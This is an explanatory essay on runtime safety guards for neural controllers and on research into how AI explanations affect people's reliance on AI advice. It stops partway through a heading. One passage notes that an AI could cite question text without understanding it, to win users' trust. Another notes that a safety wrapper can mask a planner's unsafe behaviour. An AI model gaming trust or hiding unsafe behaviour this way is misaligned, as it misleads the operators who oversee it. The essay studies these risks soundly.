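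The monitor must also act while the backup can still succeed. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 5), or 22.5 metres, to stop. If the monitor triggers braking only when an obstacle is 20 metres away, the car will hit it even if the brake controller is fully verified.

A guard can fail along with the network if they share a sensor. If the drone's wind sensor sticks at too low a reading, for example, the guard may wrongly let the drone continue. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes how ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to such shared faults, and recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor for the guard and the network.

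### The cost of cautious rules

A guard prevents some of the network's bad decisions but can also block good ones. The table shows the total penalty over the drone's 16 situations for four guards, first with a network that always chooses correctly and then with a faulty one that always continues. As before, the penalty is 1 for a needless diversion and 10 for a failed arrival.

| The guard blocks "continue" if... | Correct network | Network that always continues |
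|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 60 |
| battery below 30 and headwind above 5 | 1 | 11 |
| battery below 40 and headwind above 5 | 3 | 3 |
| battery minus headwind below 20 | 4 | 4 |

The last guard requires 10 percentage points more charge than the flight needs. It blocks all six flights that would fail, along with four that would arrive with 5 percent to spare. Even a perfect network performs worse with this guard than the two-condition rule does alone, so an overcautious guard can cancel the entire benefit of using a network.

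The best choice depends on how likely the network is to be faulty. If these were the only two possibilities, using no guard would have the lowest expected cost only if that chance were below 2 percent. The guard with the 30 percent threshold would be best between 2 and 20 percent, and the guard with the 40 percent threshold would be best above 20 percent. None of these guards would help with a network that diverts on every flight, because they can only block "continue".

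In this example, a guard using the exact formula, b < 10 + w, would not reduce performance. Real guards need margins because nobody knows exactly how much charge a flight will take or how well a car will brake. If the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs 37.5 metres to stop. A guard with one fixed distance for all weather would have to take over at that distance, which is 15 metres earlier than necessary on a dry road.

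In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this loss for mobile robots that follow a path. A region of attraction is the set of states from which the backup controller can bring the robot back to safe operation. The less precisely engineers can certify this region, the earlier the monitor has to intervene and the less freedom the network has. Their system calculates the region for current conditions while the robot is running and chooses among several backup controllers. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults, and the guard protected a robot whose network had learned by copying examples.

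Switching can also cause problems. If the drone has 38 percent charge and the headwind varies between 27 and 29 knots, the charge it needs varies between 37 and 39 percent. A simple monitor would repeatedly block and release the network, much like the repeated reversals in early versions of ACAS X. The designers could require a few percentage points of extra charge before the network regains control, but this would make the system even more cautious.

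### Safety nets that correct known mistakes

When engineers know the right answer for every possible input, they can correct the network exactly and don't need a cautious fallback. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for two simplified versions of ACAS X. They train neural networks to reproduce its tables, compare the networks with the tables at every grid point, and store the correct command wherever a network is wrong. In use, a check module returns the stored command if the current situation matches one of these corrections, and otherwise runs the network.

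The researchers train and test the networks on the same data. This is normally a serious mistake, but it makes sense here because the table contains every input the networks have to reproduce.

The networks for turns were correct at 99.65 percent of the grid points, and those for climbs and descents at 97.77 percent. With corrections, the system for turns took up 4.76 MiB and the one for climbs and descents 222.83 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte), compared with at least 4 GiB for a system that uses only tables. Corrections account for over 99 percent of the larger system's size. A less accurate network would need more corrections, but the combined system would still give the right command at every grid point.

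The guarantee is weaker between grid points. The system uses the closest point, while the original tables blend the values of neighbouring points, so the two can give different commands. Earlier researchers checked whole regions between the grid points, but for fewer situations. The simplified systems also leave out a lot. For example, they fix both aircraft at one speed when calculating turns. The full ACAS X tables could be up to 10,000 times larger, so the sizes above are a poor guide to what a real aircraft would need.

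A safety net gives certifiers strong evidence of correctness but doesn't explain its decisions to the pilot. The system for climbs and descents stores roughly 800,000 corrections, each pairing a situation with a command. If a pilot asked why the safety net had overruled the network, the only answer would be that the original table contained a different command.

### What a guard can and cannot explain

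A guard made of a few written rules can explain an intervention as well as any other rule-based system. But its message doesn't explain why the network proposed continuing. The message would be the same whether the network had misjudged the wind or had learned that the wind on this route usually drops.

When the guard doesn't intervene, the operator gets even less explanation. Suppose the network proposes diverting with 45 percent charge and a 10-knot headwind, although the flight needs only 20 percent. Diverting is always safe in this example, so no rule applies, and the operator can't tell whether the network has detected dangerous gusts or made a mistake. Approval means only that the proposal broke none of the guard's rules. If the guard has no rule about crowds, it will approve a landing beside a crowded fairground.

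A guard that intervenes without any notification can make the network look better than it is. In the cyclist test, the car always stopped, so the safety driver reasonably assumed that the planner was stopping it. CW-Net cast doubt on that assumption, but a message such as "emergency brake applied" would have immediately identified the system responsible, without any concept layer. The driver would still have needed something like CW-Net, or an engineer's analysis, to learn that the planner was not using the cyclist data.

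*Lab2Car* (2024), which describes the software wrapper that let the CW-Net researchers run their planner on a real car, acknowledges that such a wrapper can mask unsafe behaviour. Its developers suggest that engineers restrict a new planner tightly and relax the restrictions as it improves. Counting how often the wrapper changes the planner's path would help engineers decide when to relax them. But each time they do, the rules can explain fewer of the car's decisions, because the network makes more of them.

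## Do explanations help operators know when to rely on a system?

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that operators depend on trust when a system is too complex to understand fully. Designers should therefore aim for calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, not for as much trust as possible. Lee and See also asked whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or only to the system as a whole. An operator who knows that the drone's system is right on 95 flights in 100 has well-calibrated trust on average, but needs more specific information to identify the five bad recommendations. An explanation of a single decision might provide it.

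### Agreement and error recovery

The earlier formula for the joint accuracy of a system and its operator is easier to compare with experiments if a, the operator's rate of agreement with right outputs, replaces 1 − u. With the system's accuracy p and the operator's error recovery r, it becomes

pa + (1 − p)r.

An explanation that helps the operator tell good advice from bad raises a or r without lowering the other. A merely persuasive one raises a but lowers r, and the harm may not show up in joint accuracy. Suppose the drone's system is right 95 percent of the time, and its operator accepts 97 percent of its right recommendations (a) and corrects 50 percent of its wrong ones (r). A persuasive explanation that raised a to 99 percent and cut r to 20 percent would increase joint accuracy from 94.65 to 95.05 percent, but the operator would miss 40 errors in every 1,000 flights instead of 25.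 If each missed error causes a failed arrival, with a penalty of 10 points, and each wrongly rejected recommendation causes a needless diversion, with a penalty of 1 point, the total penalty per 1,000 flights rises from about 279 points to 410.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates among science and engineering students. In one experiment, 80 students each answered ten logic questions like those on the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each question. The researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten suggestions were right (p = 0.6), and randomly assigned 20 students to each of four groups.

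| What the students saw | Agreement with right answers (a) | Recovery from wrong answers (r) | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's suggestions were right 60 percent of the time. Students who saw the model's explanations accepted 89.2 percent of its right answers and corrected 47.5 percent of its wrong ones, for a joint accuracy of 72.5 percent (0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5). Students who saw the answer alone accepted 62.5 percent of the right answers and corrected 27.5 percent of the wrong ones, for a joint accuracy of 48.5 percent (0.6 × 62.5 + 0.4 × 27.5). Of the 24-point difference, 16 points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from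 correcting more wrong ones. A student who accepted every suggestion without reading the question would have scored 60 percent. Only the group with the model's explanations beat that, and even they failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

The difference in accuracy was statistically significant against every other group. The evidence on recovery is a little less secure because the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, one of which is probably a copying mistake.

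On visual puzzles, explanations did not have this effect. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes that follow hidden rules, with one panel missing, and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. In the first puzzle experiment, 27 master's students answered each puzzle three times: unaided, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent with the AI's answer but did not improve further with the explanation (48.8 percent). Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed with the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

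In the second puzzle experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 solved ten puzzles each, and the AI was again right on six. Students without AI scored 24.6 percent. The four groups with AI scored between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, and no form of support was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. Students who read a language model's explanations recovered from 16.2 percent of its errors (13 of 80), while those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5 percent (30 of 80). The variation in recovery across the four groups was not statistically significant (p = .055). These two groups also saw answers from different models, so some of the errors may have been easier to spot.

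Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal argument better than a pattern of shapes, because the reader has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. They also acknowledge that the models and the quality of the explanations differed between the tasks. The prompts differed too. Cohen and colleagues asked the model to comment on every answer option for the logic questions, but only to justify its best choice for the puzzles. Students working on the puzzles could therefore judge whether the case for one option was convincing, but couldn't compare it with reasons for or against the others.

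How useful the probabilities were depended on the model that produced them. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the logic questions. The puzzle network spread its probabilities more widely, which made them more informative. Cohen and colleagues calculated that joint accuracy would have been 69.5 percent if the system had used its own answer whenever its top two probabilities were more than 10 points apart, and the student's answer otherwise. The same students achieved 60.5 percent when they decided for themselves when to rely on the system.

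Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a person may agree with a system's right answer without having used it. The logic experiment had no group without AI, so nobody knows how many of the right answers students would have found on their own. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures, introduced in 2023, that avoid this problem by recording the person's own answer first. The first is how often people who were wrong switch to the system's right answer, and the second is how often people who were right keep their answer when the system is wrong. Of the 22 reliance studies in their review, 20 asked for an answer before showing the advice. But answering first can itself reduce over-reliance, and an operator with a few seconds to accept or override a diversion has no time to do it.

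### Earlier experiments found little benefit

The result on the logic questions is unusual. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on similar LSAT questions and on judging the sentiment of reviews, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and the AI together did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

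*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

Most of these experiments predate the language models of 2025 and 2026, and the newer models may explain better. Cohen and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points, while expert explanations taken from the 2021 experiment raised it by only 7. But one experiment with 20 people in each group isn't enough to establish that better models have solved the problem, especially as the same researchers found no such benefit on the puzzles.

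### When checking costs less than redoing the task

The leading account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps when it makes checking the output take less effort than redoing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with 731 people who used a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Over-reliance changed with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. They concluded that explanations may have had no effect in some earlier studies because those explanations did not make checking much easier.

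In the drone example, suppose the system wrongly recommends continuing on one flight in 20, and comparing its message with the weather report catches half of these errors. With a penalty of 10 for each wrong decision to continue, the check reduces the average penalty per flight by 0.05 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.25, which is more than the penalty of 0.1 for reading the message. Working out the whole decision from the flight data would catch every error and reduce the average penalty by 0.5, but if that work carries a penalty of 0.6, the operator is better off not doing it. Without the message, the sensible choice is therefore to accept the recommendation without checking it.

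If the system improves until it is wrong on only one flight in 100, the quick check saves only 0.05, less than its penalty of 0.1. Accepting everything is then a reasonable use of limited attention, even though it looks like complacency. Raees and Papangelis give a related example about stakes: people are less likely to over-rely on advice about an email to their boss than on advice about the sentiment of a tweet.

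This account fits the students' results fairly well. Students can compare a sentence about a logic question with the question, which is on the same screen, whereas following a verbal description of a visual pattern may take as long as solving the puzzle. But the expert explanations were also short sentences about the same logic questions, and they helped much less. Nobody measured how long students needed to check either kind, so it is easy to fit the account to the results afterwards. To test it properly, researchers have to vary how much effort checking takes, as they did in the maze experiments.

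The account also implies that an explanation can help without being faithful. If a language model points to a flaw in an argument, a student can look for the flaw whether or not it influenced the model's answer. A drone operator can likewise check the wind speed given in a message. Faithfulness matters more when the operator has no independent evidence, or wants to predict what the system will do next, as the safety driver did in the track tests of CW-Net.

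### Explanations that point to evidence

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) describes 23 experienced quiz players who formed teams in live competitions and chose AI teammates from 16 systems. When humans had the final say, the team first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then decided. Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59.4 percent, and the teams' final answers 81.7 percent.

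Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. This fits the idea that explanations help when they are easy to check, since a player can look back at the clue. However, Gor and colleagues didn't assign the explanations at random, and a system that cites clues well may also answer easier questions or be better in other ways.

They also compared the features of explanations that predicted an answer was right with those that predicted players would choose it. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, were among the best signs that an AI was right. Players responded more to quotations and to wording that resembled the question. Only use of evidence ranked near the top for both, so citing clues is useful, but a system could exploit this by quoting the question without understanding it.

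Overall, the players relied on the AIs well. They gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7 percent of the time, and failed to adopt an available right answer 3.9 percent of the time. But if one of the two AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed the right one 64.5 percent of the time. When players revised an answer, an observer attributed 54.8 percent of the decisions to agreement between the AIs and only 4.4 percent to explanations. Two displays that use the same faulty wind sensor could falsely reassure a drone operator in the same way.

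Teams could also silence an AI teammate before it answered, which is closer to deciding whether to let a drone fly unsupervised. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing this than they would have by leaving their AIs active. However, they silenced an AI at the best moment only 9 percent of the time, and usually did it too late, after the AI had lost them points.

### Explanations and responsibility

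Explanations may also make people feel less responsible for a decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people online to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI gave them advice that was right half the time because the researchers had altered some of its inputs to cause errors. About half of the participants also saw Shapley values for the car's features.

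Participants who thought the AI was more transparent also thought it was more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Those who held either of these two beliefs more strongly abandoned right answers for the AI's wrong ones more often. Among participants with similar views of the AI's competence and responsibility, those who thought it more transparent made fewer such mistakes, but the two harmful associations together outweighed this helpful one. Perceived transparency, competence and responsibility were not significantly related to how often participants corrected their own mistakes with the AI's help. On average, participants switched from right to wrong about once in the twelve tasks and from wrong to right 0.6 times, so the AI made them less accurate overall.

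This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, but they measured the beliefs with a questionnaire after the task. People who had followed the AI may have called it competent to justify that choice. The correlation between seeing explanations and adopting wrong advice was only 0.105, which in a sample of 200 could easily be due to chance. Shapley values are also hard to check in this task, since someone who doesn't know what a car is worth can't tell whether the AI has given too much weight to the car's mileage.

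### Beginners and experts

How well users can check an explanation probably depends on what they already know. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Participants had help from an AI that was right about ten of the photographs. Some saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar photographs or an explanation written by a language model.

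When the AI was right, the written explanation raised people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 without it. Because the AI was usually right, the average gain was still larger with the explanation, at 7.7 points against 4.8. If people reacted the same way to a worse AI, they would do worse with the explanation than with the prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58 percent. Explanations of wrong predictions rarely described features that weren't there, but they presented ambiguous ones, such as a slight asymmetry, as signs of the wrong diagnosis. A beginner can see the asymmetry but doesn't know how much of it is normal.

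The researchers gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy with any type of explanation. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points with the bare prediction and 18 with the written explanation, although this difference could be due to chance (p = .268). The written explanations did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy.

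In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe (2026) summarizes the results by saying that clinicians caught errors that non-experts missed. But the doctors were right only 11.5 percent of the time without help, so there were few correct answers that a wrong prediction could have changed. Medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did, which is better evidence that expertise protects people. Even doctors seem to have deferred more when they saw the AI's answer and written explanation before forming their own view. The share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points.

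Other studies of trained users are more favourable to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. The benefit did not depend on their experience.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and a short description. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation, and 12.2 points more often than those who worked without AI.

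Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being better able to spot the model's errors, but their figures give little support to that explanation. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30 percent of the time when shown step-by-step reasoning, and 25 to 31 percent of the time without it. They followed right diagnoses 91 to 94 percent of the time with the reasoning and 81 to 90 percent without it. The explanations seem to have reduced under-reliance more than over-reliance. This can still be valuable, but it would not protect patients from the model's mistakes.

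The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80 percent of its diagnoses instead of 75, which probably explains part of the benefit. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference in accuracy. It was not significant when they looked only at cases on which the model did equally well in every group, but that excluded many of the cases where advice could make a difference.

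Bad advice can mislead even trained people. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though many of the explanations contained errors.

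### Telling people about a system's limits

Designers can also describe a system's weaknesses before people use it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 British adults one of five introductions to an AI that assesses skin lesions. The most candid one showed that blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. Each person then saw 15 predictions, each with a reliability score and a heatmap, and rated how much to trust them.

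The candid introduction changed people's ratings of individual predictions compared with an introduction without examples. It had no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole and did not consistently bring the ratings closer to the AI's real performance. Showing people good examples instead of bad ones made no detectable difference.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. The cases explained about 31 percent of the variation in how far people's trust was from the AI's measured performance, and the introduction added about 3 percent. But some of that difference arises because the measure itself depends on how often the AI was right in the cases shown. Someone who gave every prediction a rating of 70 would look well calibrated if the AI was right 70 percent of the time, but badly calibrated if it was right half the time.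 The cases explained 6.4 percent of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction explained a further 5.4 percent.

People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 predictions, which is unsurprising because the researchers never told them which predictions were right. The quiz players, who saw the results as they competed, became much better at choosing between AIs that disagreed. On the hardest questions, the share of times they picked the right AI rose from 27 percent to 75 percent.

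### What trust ratings leave out

Many studies measure trust with a questionnaire but never check whether people rely on the system at the right times. Truss and Schmitt (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people visual explanations of AI decisions with and without text written by a language model. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. These higher ratings are not necessarily a success, because an explanation that made people accept more wrong answers could also produce them.

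Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate, as they did in the puzzle experiments. On the logic questions, students rated their trust in the model's probabilities slightly higher than their trust in the expert explanations (4.00 against 3.80, a difference that was not statistically significant), although they were less accurate with the probabilities.

It is also unclear what people mean by trust when they rate it on a scale. Ventura and colleagues asked people separately how much they trusted a prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was likely to be. The three sets of answers correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93, so most people seem to have treated them as nearly the same question.

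Measures of reliance have a different weakness because they require the researcher to know the right answer. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes a hiker who follows an AI's correct advice about which path is shorter, then slips in a storm because that path has no shelter. The hiker relied on the AI appropriately but was answering the wrong question. If the drone correctly calculates that it should divert, but its operator refuses because the landing site is beside a crowded fairground, a researcher who scored only the battery calculation would count the refusal as under-reliance.

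### Few trained operators and little time pressure

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online workers, and about a third used a simulated AI. These participants usually have little at stake and no experience of the system's failures. The results may therefore apply to a member of the public checking a mole but not to a drone operator, who has practised with the same system and knows roughly how much charge a flight should take.

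Most participants also had far more time than the drone's operator. In the car experiment, they spent a little over a minute on each price. The radiologists' step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, which would take most people about 45 seconds to read. The quiz players worked in conditions closer to real operations, because they had experience, rivals and something to lose, but they could still discuss each answer with their teammates.

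An operator with only a few seconds to act may skip an explanation that would have helped, or may notice only that the system gives one and take that as a sign that the system is competent. Airline pilots are trained operators who work under this kind of pressure, but the collision-avoidance systems TCAS and ACAS X give them commands without reasons, so we can't tell from pilots' compliance records what an explanation would change.

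## What should a short explanation contain, and should it be words or a picture?

In three seconds, an operator can read about a dozen words or glance at one picture. A designer has to decide what an explanation should contain, how long it should be, whether to use words or a picture, and when to show it. Researchers have tested all of these choices, but seldom with trained operators under time pressure.

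### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller (2019) calls an answer to such a question contrastive in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research from philosophy and psychology. The right answer depends on the alternative the person has in mind, which they often don't state.

Suppose the drone diverts with 25 percent charge in a 20-knot headwind, and its operator asks why. If the operator expected it to continue, a good answer is that the flight needs 30 percent. That answer doesn't help an operator who expected it to divert to a different landing site and needs to know how the two sites compare. A one-line message has to answer whichever question the designer thinks most likely. Predicting that question is easy enough when the system only continues or diverts, but ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance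 system for large drones, chooses among five turn commands, so its operator could have any of four alternatives in mind.

Miller also found that when people explain something, they mention only one or two of its many causes and tend to pick the unusual ones. If the drone reaches this point with its usual 25 percent charge but faces a 20-knot headwind instead of the usual 10, "headwind 20 knots, usually 10" is a better explanation than the battery level.

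A short explanation can also mislead by what it leaves out, as "Battery under 40 percent" did by omitting the wind. A reasonable safeguard is to include every reading that could plausibly have changed the decision. With the battery at 25 percent and the wind at 20 knots, that means including both.

### What, why and what next

The transparency model by Chen and colleagues, which van de Merwe and colleagues described for a soldiers' robot, offers a checklist for the content. Its full name is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, and the model has a level of information for each. The drone's message could include:

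- Level 1, what the system is doing: "Diverting. Battery 25 percent, headwind 20 knots."
- Level 2, why: "Destination needs 30 percent."
- Level 3, what it expects and how uncertain that is: "Would be 5 points short, or 3 to 7 if the wind changes by 2 knots."

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested these levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Thirty people managed a group of unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent that recommended plans and was sometimes wrong. As the display added reasons and then predictions, they made better decisions about when to follow the agent, with no increase in workload or response time. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues also found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload.

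These results are encouraging, but choosing between plans for several vehicles takes longer than accepting or rejecting one diversion. More information can also be a burden. Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025), in *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, cite an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people watched an AI play a game. More extensive explanations helped them understand the AI better, but also increased their mental load and, in part, worsened their performance.

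### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence figure is the shortest way to express uncertainty, and people respond strongly to it. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to each approve or refuse eight loan applications. When the AI displayed high confidence, people followed it more often and found the task less demanding.

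Showing the AI's confidence can improve decisions too. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) report an experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes in which 18 of the 108 participants saw the AI's confidence alongside their own. These participants became significantly more accurate, although they did not trust the system more. As with ChatGPT-5's probabilities for the logic questions, the benefit depends on the AI being right more often when it is more confident.

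Even an accurate figure can be hard to act on. Suppose the drone recommends continuing and estimates a 90 percent chance of arriving. If the penalty is 10 for a failed arrival and 1 for a needless diversion, continuing has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 10, or 1.0, while diverting has one of 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. The drone should divert unless the chance of arriving is at least 91 percent. No operator should have to work this out in flight, so the display could show both numbers, as in "90 percent likely to arrive, 91 required". This wording also makes clear that the percentage is the chance of arriving, whereas "90 percent confident" could also mean confidence that continuing is the right decision.

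A designer can also explain the confidence itself. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) reports two studies in which people saw what would have to change to raise or lower a model's confidence. Compared with people who saw no explanation, they did better on a prediction task and trusted the model more. For the drone, the explanation might give the headwind at which arrival would become too unlikely to justify continuing.

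### Longer explanations and unearned confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether longer explanations help people judge an answer. The researchers showed 301 people answers from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. For 179 of them, they also varied the length of the explanation. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence in it.

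Adding about a hundred words to an explanation made people more confident in the answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person had rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 54 percent with the long explanations and 57 percent with the nine-word versions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The difference between the long and short versions was not reliable.

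The models' internal probabilities did much better by the same measure, separating right answers from wrong ones 75 to 78 percent of the time. The researchers then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match those probabilities, with "I am not sure" for a low one and "I am sure" for a high one. There, people's confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely.

However, this did not help people choose more right answers themselves. Most knew little about the subjects, and when they overruled a model they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who doesn't have a better one. But the drone's operator can always divert, so a doubtful "continue" gives them a reason to do so, even if they don't know what is wrong.

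The models in this experiment are several generations old, but the effect of length is on the people reading, so the models' age should matter less. Long explanations can also help. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, ChatGPT-5's explanations greatly improved students' accuracy on the logic questions, probably because the explanations were easy to check.

This suggests that every phrase in a message to an operator should give them something to check. For example, the operator can compare "at 20 knots" with a weather report, while "After analysing current flight conditions" takes longer to read and gives them nothing to compare.

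### Text and graphics in two phone apps

Hein and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with text than with graphics, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Their 293 participants, mostly students, imagined using a weather app to decide whether a friend's lemon tree could stay on the balcony overnight, and a sleep-tracking app that advised them to get up earlier. Some saw only the forecast or advice. Others also saw either a two-sentence explanation or a graphic meant to contain the same information. In the weather app, the text gave the forecast's possible error in degrees, and the graphic showed it as a shaded band.

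The researchers tested understanding by asking people to pick the correct description of how each app worked from four options. People given the text chose correctly 24 percentage points more often than those given no explanation, and 13 points more often than those given the graphic. The graphic's advantage over no explanation was not statistically significant (p = .073). People also rated the text 0.84 points higher for satisfaction on a seven-point scale.

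The difference in satisfaction was larger for the weather app, possibly because a band of uncertainty is harder to interpret than the sleep app's simple graphs with smiley faces. Hein and colleagues also suggest that people may have had firmer expectations of weather apps because they knew them better. How well people thought they understood was only weakly correlated (0.13) with how well they actually understood, so asking operators which display they find clearer would be a poor way to choose one.

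This experiment tested people who were seeing a display for the first time, without time pressure. A drone operator who has used the same gauge for months no longer needs to work out what it means, so the results are a better guide to what a new operator or a member of the public will understand without training.

### A heatmap for air traffic controllers

Pictures have a clearer advantage when the decision is about space. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested a visual explanation with 11 expert controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. A program searched for ways to keep aircraft apart and recommended a change of route. One display showed the recommended route, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. A second display added a heatmap of the routes the program had tried,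 with green where aircraft would stay more than 7 nautical miles apart and red where they would come closer.

The heatmap lets controllers answer contrastive questions that the designer did not anticipate. A controller who wonders why an aircraft shouldn't turn left can check whether the area to its left is red. Answering every such question in words would take a long list of sentences.

Brain recordings showed that the controllers had a lower mental workload with the heatmap. The effect was small, explaining about 1.6 percent of the variation, and was measured in one scenario per display. The controllers were also somewhat more willing to use the tool with the heatmap. The researchers did not report whether the controllers decided faster or more accurately, which matters more for safety.

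In interviews, the experts still preferred the plain display. They worried the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide important information, and participants thought the plain version let them resolve conflicts faster. The findings from the brain recordings and the interviews can both be accurate, because a picture might make one decision easier while making it harder for a controller to watch everything else.

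Cartocci and colleagues chose a picture partly because they expected text to draw too much attention from the radar display, but they did not test text. The evidence from other workplaces is even weaker. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) compared warnings alone about a factory press with warnings that added causes, confidence and suggested repairs. Apak favours the fuller warnings, but only three operators took part and the paper reports no measured times or scores.

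The drone decides whether to divert by comparing two numbers, so a picture adds less than it does for crossing flight paths. A map is more useful for explaining the choice of landing site, because it could show the operator that the site is next to a crowded fairground, which a message about battery and wind would not.

### Rules, examples and counterfactuals

The kind of reason an explanation gives may matter as much as whether it uses words or a picture. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of explanation in a system that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Some participants saw the rule behind the advice and others saw a similar past case. Only the rules improved participants' understanding of the system, and only slightly. Neither kind of explanation led to better decisions than the advice alone, and both seemed to persuade people to follow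 the advice even when it was wrong. The researchers point out that both explained only a single decision and left out why the rule made sense, which was also Clancey's complaint about MYCIN.

Cau and Spano compared more kinds of explanation in their loan experiment. Participants saw the AI's prediction with similar cases, the importance of each feature, a rule or a counterfactual. Feature importance, which researchers have studied most, did not make people more accurate than the other conditions did. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, although people found them less understandable. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also made people more likely to follow it and reduced their mental effort.

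The benefit was clearest when the AI was right, so this isn't evidence that counterfactuals help people catch errors. They could plausibly help the drone's operator do so, however, because "would continue at 15 knots" gives a number that the operator can compare directly with a weather report. The applicants' files in a loan experiment contain no independent reading of this kind.

### Asking the system questions

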